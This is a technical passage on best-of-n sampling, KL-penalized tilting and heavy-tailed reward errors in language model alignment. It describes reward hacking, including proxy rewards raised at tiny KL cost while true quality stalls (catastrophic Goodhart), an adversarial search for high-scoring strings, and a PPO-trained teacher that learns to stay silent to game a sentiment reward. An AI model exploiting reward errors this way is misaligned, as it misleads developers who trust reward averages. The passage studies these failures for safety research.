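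Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability by at most n, even if rewards tie or some outputs are common. It can return an output $y$ only if $y$ is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most $n\,\pi_0(y)$. The same argument works for any group of outputs and any reward, even a heavy-tailed one.

Shapira and colleagues point out that this reweighting describes best-of-n exactly, whereas the exponential tilt is an idealized limit of training. They also derive a condition like the one for tilting. Best-of-n makes a behavior more common if and only if the base-model average of $u^{n-1}$ is higher for outputs with the behavior than for those without it.

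Since $n\,u^{n-1}=n\,e^{(n-1)\ln u}$, best-of-n is a tilt with reward $\ln u$ and strength $n-1$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes best-of-n as essentially equivalent to RLHF with a monotone transformation of the reward. The transformation compresses the top of the reward scale. With n = 1,000, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at the 99.9th percentile by 368 and that of the best output by 1,000, however far apart their original rewards are.

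Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-n exactly equals a tilt by the original reward only if the rewards have a maximum and the shortfall from it follows an exponential distribution. This condition may explain why the two distributions were never more than 0.01 nats apart in some earlier simulations with randomly generated models and rewards, n up to 1,000, and more than 1,000 possible outputs. The rewards in those simulations were logarithms of random probabilities, and such logarithms meet the condition if the probabilities are roughly uniform up to some maximum.

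### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Sampling from the base model is equivalent to drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and returning the output at that quantile. Best-of-n draws n such numbers and keeps the largest, which has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions of $u$ is

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\big(n\,u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ under the second distribution. For n = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats.

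Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model, though many papers had used it as the exact value. The output is a function of $u$, and applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them but can reduce it a lot. Suppose a base model gives a good answer and a bad answer with equal probability. Best-of-n then returns the good one with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases.

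The formula is accurate for long and varied texts. Its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output, which comes to 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 if no output has a probability above one in a billion. The formula is less accurate for prompts with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues found that when they asked the language model Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overstated the divergence even at n of about 20.

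A low KL divergence at one value of n can also be a poor guide to the divergence at larger n. In another of their examples, the highest-scoring output has a probability of one in 10,000, and four other outputs share the remaining probability equally. The exact KL divergence is 1.4 nats for n = 100 and 1.8 nats for n = 1,000. At n = 10,000 it reaches 5.7 nats, and best-of-n returns the rare output 63% of the time.

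The table is for a group of long texts that rank above all others and together have a base probability of one in a million. It compares the group's probability under best-of-n with the highest probability any model could give it at the same KL divergence, according to the two-outcome bound for KL budgets.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Probability under best-of-n | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
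| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | just under 0.1% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.0% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% | 94% |

At n = 1,000, best-of-n returns one of these texts less than once in a thousand answers, but another model with the same KL divergence from the base model, 5.9 nats, could return one almost half the time. A developer therefore can't infer much from KL divergence alone about how often a system produces rare outputs.

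KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and a moderate average can include a few enormous ratios, but best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds a family of stricter divergences for best-of-n. The strictest is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, which it bounds by $\ln n$. For long texts, the average log ratio under best-of-n is only about one nat below this bound.

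### Large deviations in long texts

Despite this difference, researchers proved in 2024 that best-of-n and tilting become nearly the same for long texts under certain assumptions. Their simplified language model draws each of $m$ tokens independently from the same distribution $p$. Each token $a$ has a fixed reward $r(a)$, and a text's reward is the sum over its tokens. The tilted model has a KL budget of $m\delta$, or $\delta$ nats per token. Best-of-n uses $n=e^{m\delta}$ draws, which keeps its KL divergence within the same budget.

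The proof uses large-deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the number of terms grows. The same work illustrates the theory with an example that uses a three-letter alphabet.

| Token | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| B | 30% | 0 |
| C | 50% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The average reward per token under the base model is 0.70. To find the probability of a much higher average in a text of $m$ tokens, we group texts by their type, which is the share of each token. A text with 48% A, 12% B and 40% C has the type (0.48, 0.12, 0.40). There are $3^m$ texts but at most $(m+1)^3$ types, because each token's count is a whole number between 0 and $m$.

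All texts of a type $s$ have the same probability, the product of $p_a^{m s_a}$ over the tokens. The number of such texts is about $e^{mH(s)}$, where $H(s)=-\sum_a s_a\ln s_a$ is the entropy of the type. Multiplying the two gives

$$\Pr(\text{type } s)\approx e^{mH(s)}\prod_a p_a^{\,m s_a}=e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,p)}$$

The approximation omits factors polynomial in $m$, which matter little next to an exponential. So the probability of a type shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, at a rate equal to the KL divergence between the type and the token probabilities.

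We next add up the probabilities of all types with some property, such as an average reward of at least 1.14. The sum has only polynomially many terms, and each is exponentially small, so the largest term determines the sum's exponent. This is Sanov's theorem: under mild conditions on a set of types, the probability that a text's type lies in the set is about $e^{-mD}$, where $D$ is the smallest KL divergence from $p$ of any type in the set.

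For the average reward per token, the exponent is the rate function $I(t)$, the smallest KL divergence from $p$ of any type with average reward $t$. As with whole outputs, the distribution that achieves a given average reward at the lowest KL divergence is a tilted one. Here it is the token distribution $p_\beta(a)=p(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}/Z(\beta)$, with β chosen so that its average reward equals $t$. Computing its KL divergence from $p$ gives

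$$I(t)=\beta t-\ln Z(\beta)$$

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) applies the same formula to sums of independent random terms and uses tilting to simulate rare events. The rate function is zero at the base average and curves upward on both sides. Its slope at $t$ is the β that makes the tilted average equal to $t$.

In the three-letter example, a tilt with β = 1 changes the token probabilities to 48%, 12% and 40%. The average reward rises to 1.14, and the rate is 0.221. The probability that a 100-token text from the base model has an average reward of at least 1.14 is therefore roughly $e^{-22}$, or one in four billion.

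### Why typical outputs agree

The rate function also determines what best-of-n finds. Among $n=e^{m\delta}$ texts, the expected number with an average reward of at least $t$ is about

$$n\,e^{-mI(t)}=e^{m(\delta-I(t))}$$

If $I(t)$ is less than δ, this number grows exponentially with length, so best-of-n will almost certainly find such a text. If $I(t)$ is greater than δ, the number shrinks toward zero. The average reward of the best text therefore converges to the $r^*$ above the base average where $I(r^*)=\delta$.

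The tilted model gives the same value. Because the reward is a sum over tokens, tilting a whole text is the same as tilting each token separately, here with a KL divergence of δ per token. By the definition of the rate function, the tilted token distribution with this divergence has average reward $r^*$, and the average over a long text will be close to $r^*$. In the three-letter example with δ = 0.221, both methods typically produce texts with an average reward of about 1.14.

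Equal average rewards would not normally imply similar distributions, but here they do, because the tilted model is the unique best model within its KL budget. Writing $\pi_\beta$ for the tilted model, the KL divergence of best-of-n from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[r]+m\ln Z(\beta)$$

The first term is at most $m\delta$, and the expected reward in the second is close to $m r^*$. Since $\delta=\beta r^*-\ln Z(\beta)$, the three terms cancel except for a remainder that grows more slowly than $m$. The KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted model therefore goes to zero.

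The two distributions can still differ despite the theorem. In the three-letter example with two-token texts, best-of-2 puts an A in the first position 33.4% of the time and in the second equally often. If the tokens were independent, as they are in the tilted model, both would be A 11.2% of the time. Under best-of-2, both are A only 7.8% of the time.

In real language models, each token depends on the preceding ones. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to Markov models, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward is a sum over transitions from one context to the next. The proof counts transitions instead of tokens, and a version of Sanov's theorem for Markov models gives the rate. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, replaces $Z(\beta)$. The three terms then cancel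 as before, and the KL divergence per token again goes to zero.

This makes the result more relevant to language models, which have a limited context window and are therefore formally Markov models. But the theorem describes texts much longer than needed to show the model's transition frequencies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only ten, there are $10^{50}$ possible contexts, far more than any real text could sample. Few practical rewards are sums over short contexts, either. The number of draws is also an obstacle, since a 500-token text with a budget of 0.02 nats per token requires about 22,000 draws, and one with the budget of 0.221 from the example would require about $10^{48}$.

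### Why rare outputs differ

The 2024 paper that proved the theorem for independent tokens also conjectured that best-of-n and tilting agree on atypical outputs, meaning that the average reward has the same rate function under both. Balasundaram and Rameshwar address two other questions from that paper but not this one. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, shows that the conjecture is false.

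Take an average reward $t$ above the typical value $r^*$. One draw from the base model reaches it with probability about $e^{-mI(t)}$, so at least one of $e^{m\delta}$ draws reaches it with probability about $e^{-m(I(t)-\delta)}$. Under tilting, the probability of texts with average reward $t$ is their base probability times $e^{m(\beta t-\ln Z(\beta))}$. Substituting $\ln Z(\beta)=\beta r^*-\delta$ gives the two rates:

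$$\text{best-of-n: } I(t)-\delta\qquad\qquad \text{tilting: } I(t)-\delta-\beta(t-r^*)$$

Both rates are zero at $t=r^*$. For every $t>r^*$, the best-of-n rate is larger by $\beta(t-r^*)$, so unusually high rewards are exponentially rarer under best-of-n than under tilting.

On a graph of $I(t)$, the rate for best-of-n is the height of the curve above the horizontal line at δ, and the rate for tilting is its height above the tangent at $r^*$. The curve stays close to its tangent just above $r^*$, so the tilted model still produces texts with these rewards fairly often. Best-of-n produces them less often because the curve rises from the horizontal line with slope β.

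The lower tails differ even more. Best-of-n returns a text with an average reward below $t$ only if every one of its draws falls below $t$. For values of $t$ between the base average and $r^*$, this has a probability of about

$$\exp\!\left(-e^{m(\delta-I(t))}\right)$$

which shrinks faster than any exponential in $m$, so the rate is infinite. For tilting, the formula above still applies and gives a finite rate.

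In the three-letter example, texts with an average reward of 1.50 have about three quarters of their tokens equal to A. The probability of such texts decays exponentially with length, at a rate of 0.54 per token for best-of-n and 0.17 for tilting. At 100 tokens, the probability is roughly one in $10^{23}$ for best-of-n and one in 20 million for tilting, although both methods have the same KL budget and the same typical reward.

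This is consistent with the theorem about KL divergence per token, because that divergence is an average over the outputs of best-of-n, and outputs with exponentially small probabilities contribute almost nothing to it. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the two methods produce similar typical outputs, but it can't support claims about how often they produce rare ones. The calculation above also applies to Markov models, with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue in place of $\ln Z(\beta)$.

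### Gaussian rewards

The same difference appears without any long texts if the base model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{\beta x}$ and rescaling shifts it to the right by β without changing its shape:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{\beta x}=e^{\beta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\beta)^2/2}$$

The tilted rewards therefore have mean β and standard deviation 1, and the KL divergence is $\beta^2/2$, which is 4.5 nats at β = 3. Best-of-n has the same KL divergence when n is about 244, and its average reward is then 2.8.

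Best-of-n and tilting have similar average rewards at the same KL divergence. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure), the average reward can rise by at most the order of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ if the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a standard normal reward the limit is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and tilting reaches it exactly. The largest of n Gaussian rewards grows approximately as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to $\ln n-1$, so its average reward grows at nearly the same rate as that of tilting. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ growth to explain why best-of-n with an imperfect reward can eventually favor wrong answers.

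A developer who compared only the average rewards, 3.0 and 2.8, would see a small advantage for tilting. The tails are another matter.

| Reward | Base model | Tilting, β = 3 | Best-of-244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 84% | 2.3% | practically never |
| Below 2 | 98% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Above 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 16% | 0.8% |
| Above 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.3% | 0.007% |
| Above 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.13% | 1 in 4 million |

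Rewards above 5 are about 325 times as common under tilting as under best-of-n. The density ratio at a reward of 5 is about 36,000 for tilting, while for best-of-n it can't exceed 244. The ratio for tilting passes 244 at a reward of about 3.3, so the two methods begin to differ not far above their average rewards. Best-of-n would need about 80,000 draws to return rewards above 5 as often as the tilted model does. Its average reward would then be about 4.3 and its KL divergence 10.3 nats, more than twice that of the tilted model.

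The better method depends on whether the outputs with extreme rewards are actually good. If the outputs above 5 are mistakes that the reward overrates, a developer who tests with best-of-244 and then trains to the same KL divergence will probably miss them in testing. A test of 1,000 best-of-244 answers would contain none of them 93% of the time, while 1,000 answers from the tilted model would contain about 23. If those outputs are excellent solutions, best-of-n misses most of the benefit.

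The two distributions are nevertheless close by the usual measure. The KL divergence of best-of-244 from the tilted model is about 0.6 nats. A developer who measured only this number could easily miss the factor of 325.

### Soft best-of-n

With few possible outputs, even the average rewards of best-of-n and tilting can be far apart at the same KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 returns the third output 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.42 and a KL divergence of 1.23 nats. A tilted model with β = 4.5 has the same KL divergence but returns the third output 62% of the time, for an average reward of 0.53.

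The paper's remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base model and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where r is the output's reward and β is the tilt strength. At β = 0 the choice is uniform, so the method reproduces the base model. As β grows without limit for a fixed n, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. As n grows without limit for a fixed β, it approaches the tilted model.

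The exact distribution shows why. Consider one particular draw that produces $y$, and let $Y_1,\dots,Y_{n-1}$ be the other draws. By symmetry, the probability of returning $y$ is

$$\pi_{n,\beta}(y)=\pi_0(y)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{n\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{e^{\beta r(y)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{\beta r(Y_i)}}\right]$$

When n is large, the denominator is close to $nZ$, where $Z$ is the exponential moment, so the formula approaches that of the tilted model. But the fraction never exceeds n, because the denominator is at least $e^{\beta r(y)}$. Soft best-of-n therefore has the same limit on rare outputs as ordinary best-of-n, for any β.

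If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted model from soft best-of-n is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\right)\approx\frac{e^{\beta}}{4n}$$

where the approximation is for large β. The paper also proves that a decline in proportion to 1/n is the best possible in general. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, a developer needs about 3,700 draws at β = 5 and 550,000 at β = 10. So the method imitates a weak tilt cheaply and a strong one only at great expense.

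For a rare output, most of this sampling is needed just to draw it once. Soft best-of-n can correct how best-of-n weighs the outputs it has drawn, but it can't return one that wasn't drawn. At β = 13.8, the tilted model returns a one-in-a-million output half the time if its reward is 1 higher than all others. With the same β, soft best-of-n returns it just under 0.1% of the time with a thousand draws, 37% with a million and 49% with ten million.

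*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, a related method that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. It closely approximates the tilted model when rewards are uniformly distributed. This works because averaging powers of the quantile $u$ over a Poisson-distributed exponent produces an exponential function of $u$, and uniform rewards equal their quantiles up to scale. But uniform rewards have no long upper tail. If they range from 0 to 1, tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most $\beta/(1-e^{-\beta})$, or about 10 at β = 10. The close agreement is therefore weak evidence about rewards for which tilting would make very rare outputs common.

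Choosing among complete texts also takes more samples as the texts get longer. Suppose each of 100 tokens is independently good with probability one half, and the reward is the share of good tokens. Only about one text in 3.5 million has at least 75 good tokens, so best-of-n needs millions of complete texts to find one. If the developer could score each token as the model writes it, drawing every token twice and keeping the better one would produce 75 good tokens on average with only 200 token draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses this comparison to argue for methods that select shorter pieces of text. These methods require a reward that can grade an unfinished answer, and their reweighting compounds with each selection. With two candidates per token, a complete text can become up to $2^{100}$ times as likely as under the base model, whereas best-of-n over complete texts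 can make it at most n times as likely.

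## Heavy-tailed reward errors and penalties stricter than KL

Unlike best-of-n sampling, tilting has no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become. With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can raise its average proxy reward by a very large amount while staying very close to the base model. Penalties that grow faster with the density ratio than KL does can impose a limit, but they also hold back good rare outputs.

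### When no tilted model exists

Heavy-tailed rewards make the exponential moment $Z$ infinite, so the KL-penalized objective has no upper limit and no model maximizes it. Suppose the reward of a base-model output exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for every $t$ of at least 1. The density of the reward is then $2/t^3$, and

$$Z=\int_1^\infty \frac{2\,e^{\beta t}}{t^3}\,dt=\infty\qquad\text{for every }\beta>0$$

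The rewards responsible can lie far out in the tail. At β = 0.1, the integrand falls until $t=30$ and then rises, and only one output in 900 has a reward above 30.

Real rewards are bounded, so the tilted model exists, but it may depend almost entirely on the bound's value. Suppose the developer clips the rewards in this example at a cap and tilts at β = 0.1.

| Cap | Outputs at the cap, base model | Outputs at the cap, tilted model |
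|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 2,500 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 53% |
| 200 | 1 in 40,000 | 89% |

Raising the cap makes the capped outputs rarer in the base model and more common in the tilted one. With a light tail, the cap would hardly matter. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, fewer than one tilted output in $10^{19}$ would reach a cap of 50. For this reason, *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats a bounded reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

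### A large reward gain for almost no KL divergence

In the same paper, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are models with both an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

To construct one, choose a constant $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Raise the total probability of all outputs with a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest to make room. Each promoted output is worth more than $t$, so the average reward rises by at least about $c$. If $\bar F(t)$ is the base probability of a reward above $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

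$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With the $1/t^2$ tail, c = 10 and t = 10,000, outputs above the threshold have a base probability of one in 100 million, and the new model produces them once in a thousand answers. Their density ratio is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.0105 nats because it averages the log ratio over the new model's answers, and only one in a thousand is above the threshold. The guaranteed gain in mean reward is about 10, but the actual gain is about 20 because rewards above $t$ average $2t$ with this tail. Raising the threshold to a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats.

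The construction keeps the KL divergence small only for heavy tails. The divergence is roughly $c/t$ times $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$. For the $1/t^2$ tail, the logarithm is $2\ln t$, so the divergence vanishes as $t$ grows. For a tail of $e^{-t}$, the logarithm is $t$, so the divergence stays near $c$, or 10 nats in the example. For a Gaussian tail, the divergence grows with $t$. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed rewards, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the gain in average reward disappears as the divergence goes to zero.

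Together, the two results imply that if the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the proxy's average can rise without limit at a vanishing KL divergence, while the true reward's average ends up no higher than the base model's. The paper calls this failure to improve the true reward catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, 999 of 1,000 answers are only as good as before, but a developer who looks only at the average proxy reward believes that training was a great success.

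These theorems show that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and the true reward might grow too. They worry more about developers adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. If a model already gets some extreme scores, training could then use the limited divergence to make those scores more extreme, and the quality of ordinary answers could decline because it hardly affects the average score any more. They base this argument on a toy model and did not test it in training.

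### Light tails are not enough

The paper also has a reassuring theorem. If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are light-tailed and independent of each other, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The reason is that the exponential factor splits in two:

$$e^{\beta(V+X)}=e^{\beta V}\,e^{\beta X}$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent under the base model, they remain so after tilting, and $V$ has exactly the distribution it would have if the developer had tilted by the true reward alone. The error only wastes KL divergence. If both are standard normal, a tilt raises $V$ by β and $X$ by β as well, so it costs twice the divergence of a tilt by $V$ alone. (The limit requires a finite exponential moment at every β, so a tail of exactly $e^{-t}$ is already too heavy.)

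A second pair of theorems replaces tilting with a simpler kind of optimization that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average. For example, an error with a $1/t^2$ tail exceeds 100 once in 10,000 outputs, while a standard normal true reward exceeds 100 with probability about $e^{-5000}$. A proxy reward above 100 is then almost certainly due to error, so it is not evidence of quality. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, the average true reward of the selected outputs grows without limit.

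Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, and zero on all others. The proxy is light-tailed and correct on average at every level of quality. But a mediocre output can reach a proxy reward of 10 with an error of about 4.5 standard deviations, while an output without error needs a true reward 10 standard deviations above average. High scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. The average true reward approaches 1, not zero as the paper states, because selection favors the best of the mediocre outputs. The paper's conclusion that the true reward stops improving still holds.

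Measurements on real reward models show a similar dependence. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, using six reward models. Correct responses had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but the scores of incorrect responses often had the larger variance. To see what this means for tilting, suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The exponential moment of a normal distribution is $e^{\beta\mu+\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$, so tilting multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

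$$e^{-\beta+0.625\,\beta^2}$$

At β = 0.8 the odds fall by a third. At β = 1.6 they return to their original value, and at β = 4 they are about 400 times higher. Every tail in this example is Gaussian, so light-tailed rewards don't rule out harmful optimization.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant, based on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter sequences that Llama 7B-chat had generated. The small model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on generated text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's. The generated text is better evidence because random tokens don't resemble what a base model writes.

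Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for them with a method for finding jailbreak prompts. The highest-scoring string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the language model. Returning this string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a model could instead return only the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary outputs.

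This is good evidence that the search found no exploit reachable at low KL divergence, but weaker evidence that none exists, because the calculation considers only the KL divergence needed to produce one exact string. A category of similar strings could have a much higher total base probability and so require less KL divergence. The search also covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Finally, light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward would cancel.

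Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) includes 5,000 reward samples for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the rewards was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated Gaussian. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) models the rewards for a given prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions. This mixture is also light-tailed, and the component with the larger variance usually dominates its tail.

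However, estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied the scores that a toxicity classifier gave to text from four language models. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is zero for an exponential tail and 0.5 for a $1/t^2$ tail. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

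The classifier's scale caused a second error. Its scores are probabilities, and on that scale the estimates for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log odds, the estimates at a higher threshold fell to between −0.18 and zero. Zhou considers this consistent with the results of Kwa and colleagues, though a toxicity classifier isn't a reward model.

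Even a perfectly measured tail index of zero would not prove that the KL penalty works. The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, also has a tail index of zero, but it is heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the construction requires a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats for a standard lognormal reward, compared with 0.01 for the $1/t^2$ tail. To tell such a tail from a light one, a developer has to look at how the estimates change far out in the tail, where there are few samples.

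### Clipping and rescaling rewards

A developer who suspects heavy tails can clip the reward before optimizing it. If the clipped rewards lie in a range of width $R$, tilting can multiply the odds of any group of outputs by at most $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 148 for $R = 50$ and about 485 million for $R = 200$, so clipping helps only if the range is narrow enough for the tilt strength $\beta$.

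Clipping also removes information, because all outputs above the cap receive the same reward. This may be harmless when the reward is only a rough proxy. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But Kwa and colleagues point out that some true rewards are heavy-tailed. Clipping a stock-trading system's profits would remove its incentive to consider huge gains or losses, so the clipping would itself be a reward error.

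A gentler change is to replace a positive reward $r$ with $\ln r$, which turns the exponential weight $e^{\beta r}$ into $r^\beta$. For the $1/t^2$ tail, the average of this weight is finite for every β below 2, so the tilted model exists without any cap. The ranking of outputs stays the same, so best-of-n would return the same outputs.

Tilting, by contrast, depends on the scale used to express the reward. Suppose a classifier judges one output acceptable with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.9999. At β = 1, tilting by the probabilities favors the second output by only 1%, while tilting by the log odds favors it by a factor of about 100.

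### Unfamiliar behavior under an imitative base model

Cohen and colleagues' objection to imitative base models already assumes bounded rewards, so neither clipping nor light tails would answer it. Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have generated its data, and gives a program of length $\ell$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Any program that predicts human behavior well can be modified so that, once a certain event occurs, it stops imitating people and does whatever earns the most reward. If the modification adds $\Delta$ bits, the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative weights.

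When the event occurs, the predictor therefore assigns at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to reward-maximizing behavior. A model that switches to this behavior has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats from the predictor, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, this limit would be about 14 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extremely slowly.

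Real language models are not such predictors, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in an experiment. One copy of the language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a second copy, trained with PPO, played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Instead of a penalty, the researchers built a hard limit into the teacher, so that its KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

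With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the classifier scored as neutral, and the short exchanges left room for more rewards. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

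Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (about one in $e^{10}$) has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If that is right, the trained model was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people the base model imitates. They also made the conversations longer without raising the total KL budget, which lowered the divergence per token. The share of silent turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. This is a good reason to track total divergence instead of the average per token.

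The experiment supports the claim that a model can switch to simple, inhuman behavior with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the more worrying part of the theory, that the most rewarding behavior available to a capable system would be both simple and dangerous.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious base model. It would keep a set of plausible models of human behavior and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system would ask a person for help. If the set contains the true model of human behavior, the cautious model never gives an action more than its true probability. Any KL budget relative to the cautious model is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the true model, but nobody knows how to compute the cautious model at scale.

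### Penalties on large density ratios

The other remedy is to keep the base model and change the measure of distance. KL divergence counts a density ratio of 100,000 as only 11.5, its logarithm. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself under the new model and subtracts one. Both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which have an order α above 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

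The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity.

The order makes a large difference to the ceiling on rare events. For an event that goes from probability $p$ to $q$, a Rényi budget of $K$ nats at α = 2 requires $q^2/p+(1-q)^2/(1-p)\le e^K$, so the highest possible value is

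$$q=p+\sqrt{p(1-p)(e^K-1)}$$

The table gives the ceilings for an event with a base probability of one in a million.

| Budget | KL divergence | Rényi, α = 2 | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 2 nats | 18% | 0.25% | 0.0007% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

The ceilings apply equally to rare mistakes and rare correct solutions. Some other distances are worse than KL divergence at limiting increases in rare outputs. Under a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event, raising an event's probability from zero to 0.1% uses as much of the limit as raising it from 50% to 50.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best model under such a limit increases the probability of only reward-maximizing actions, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

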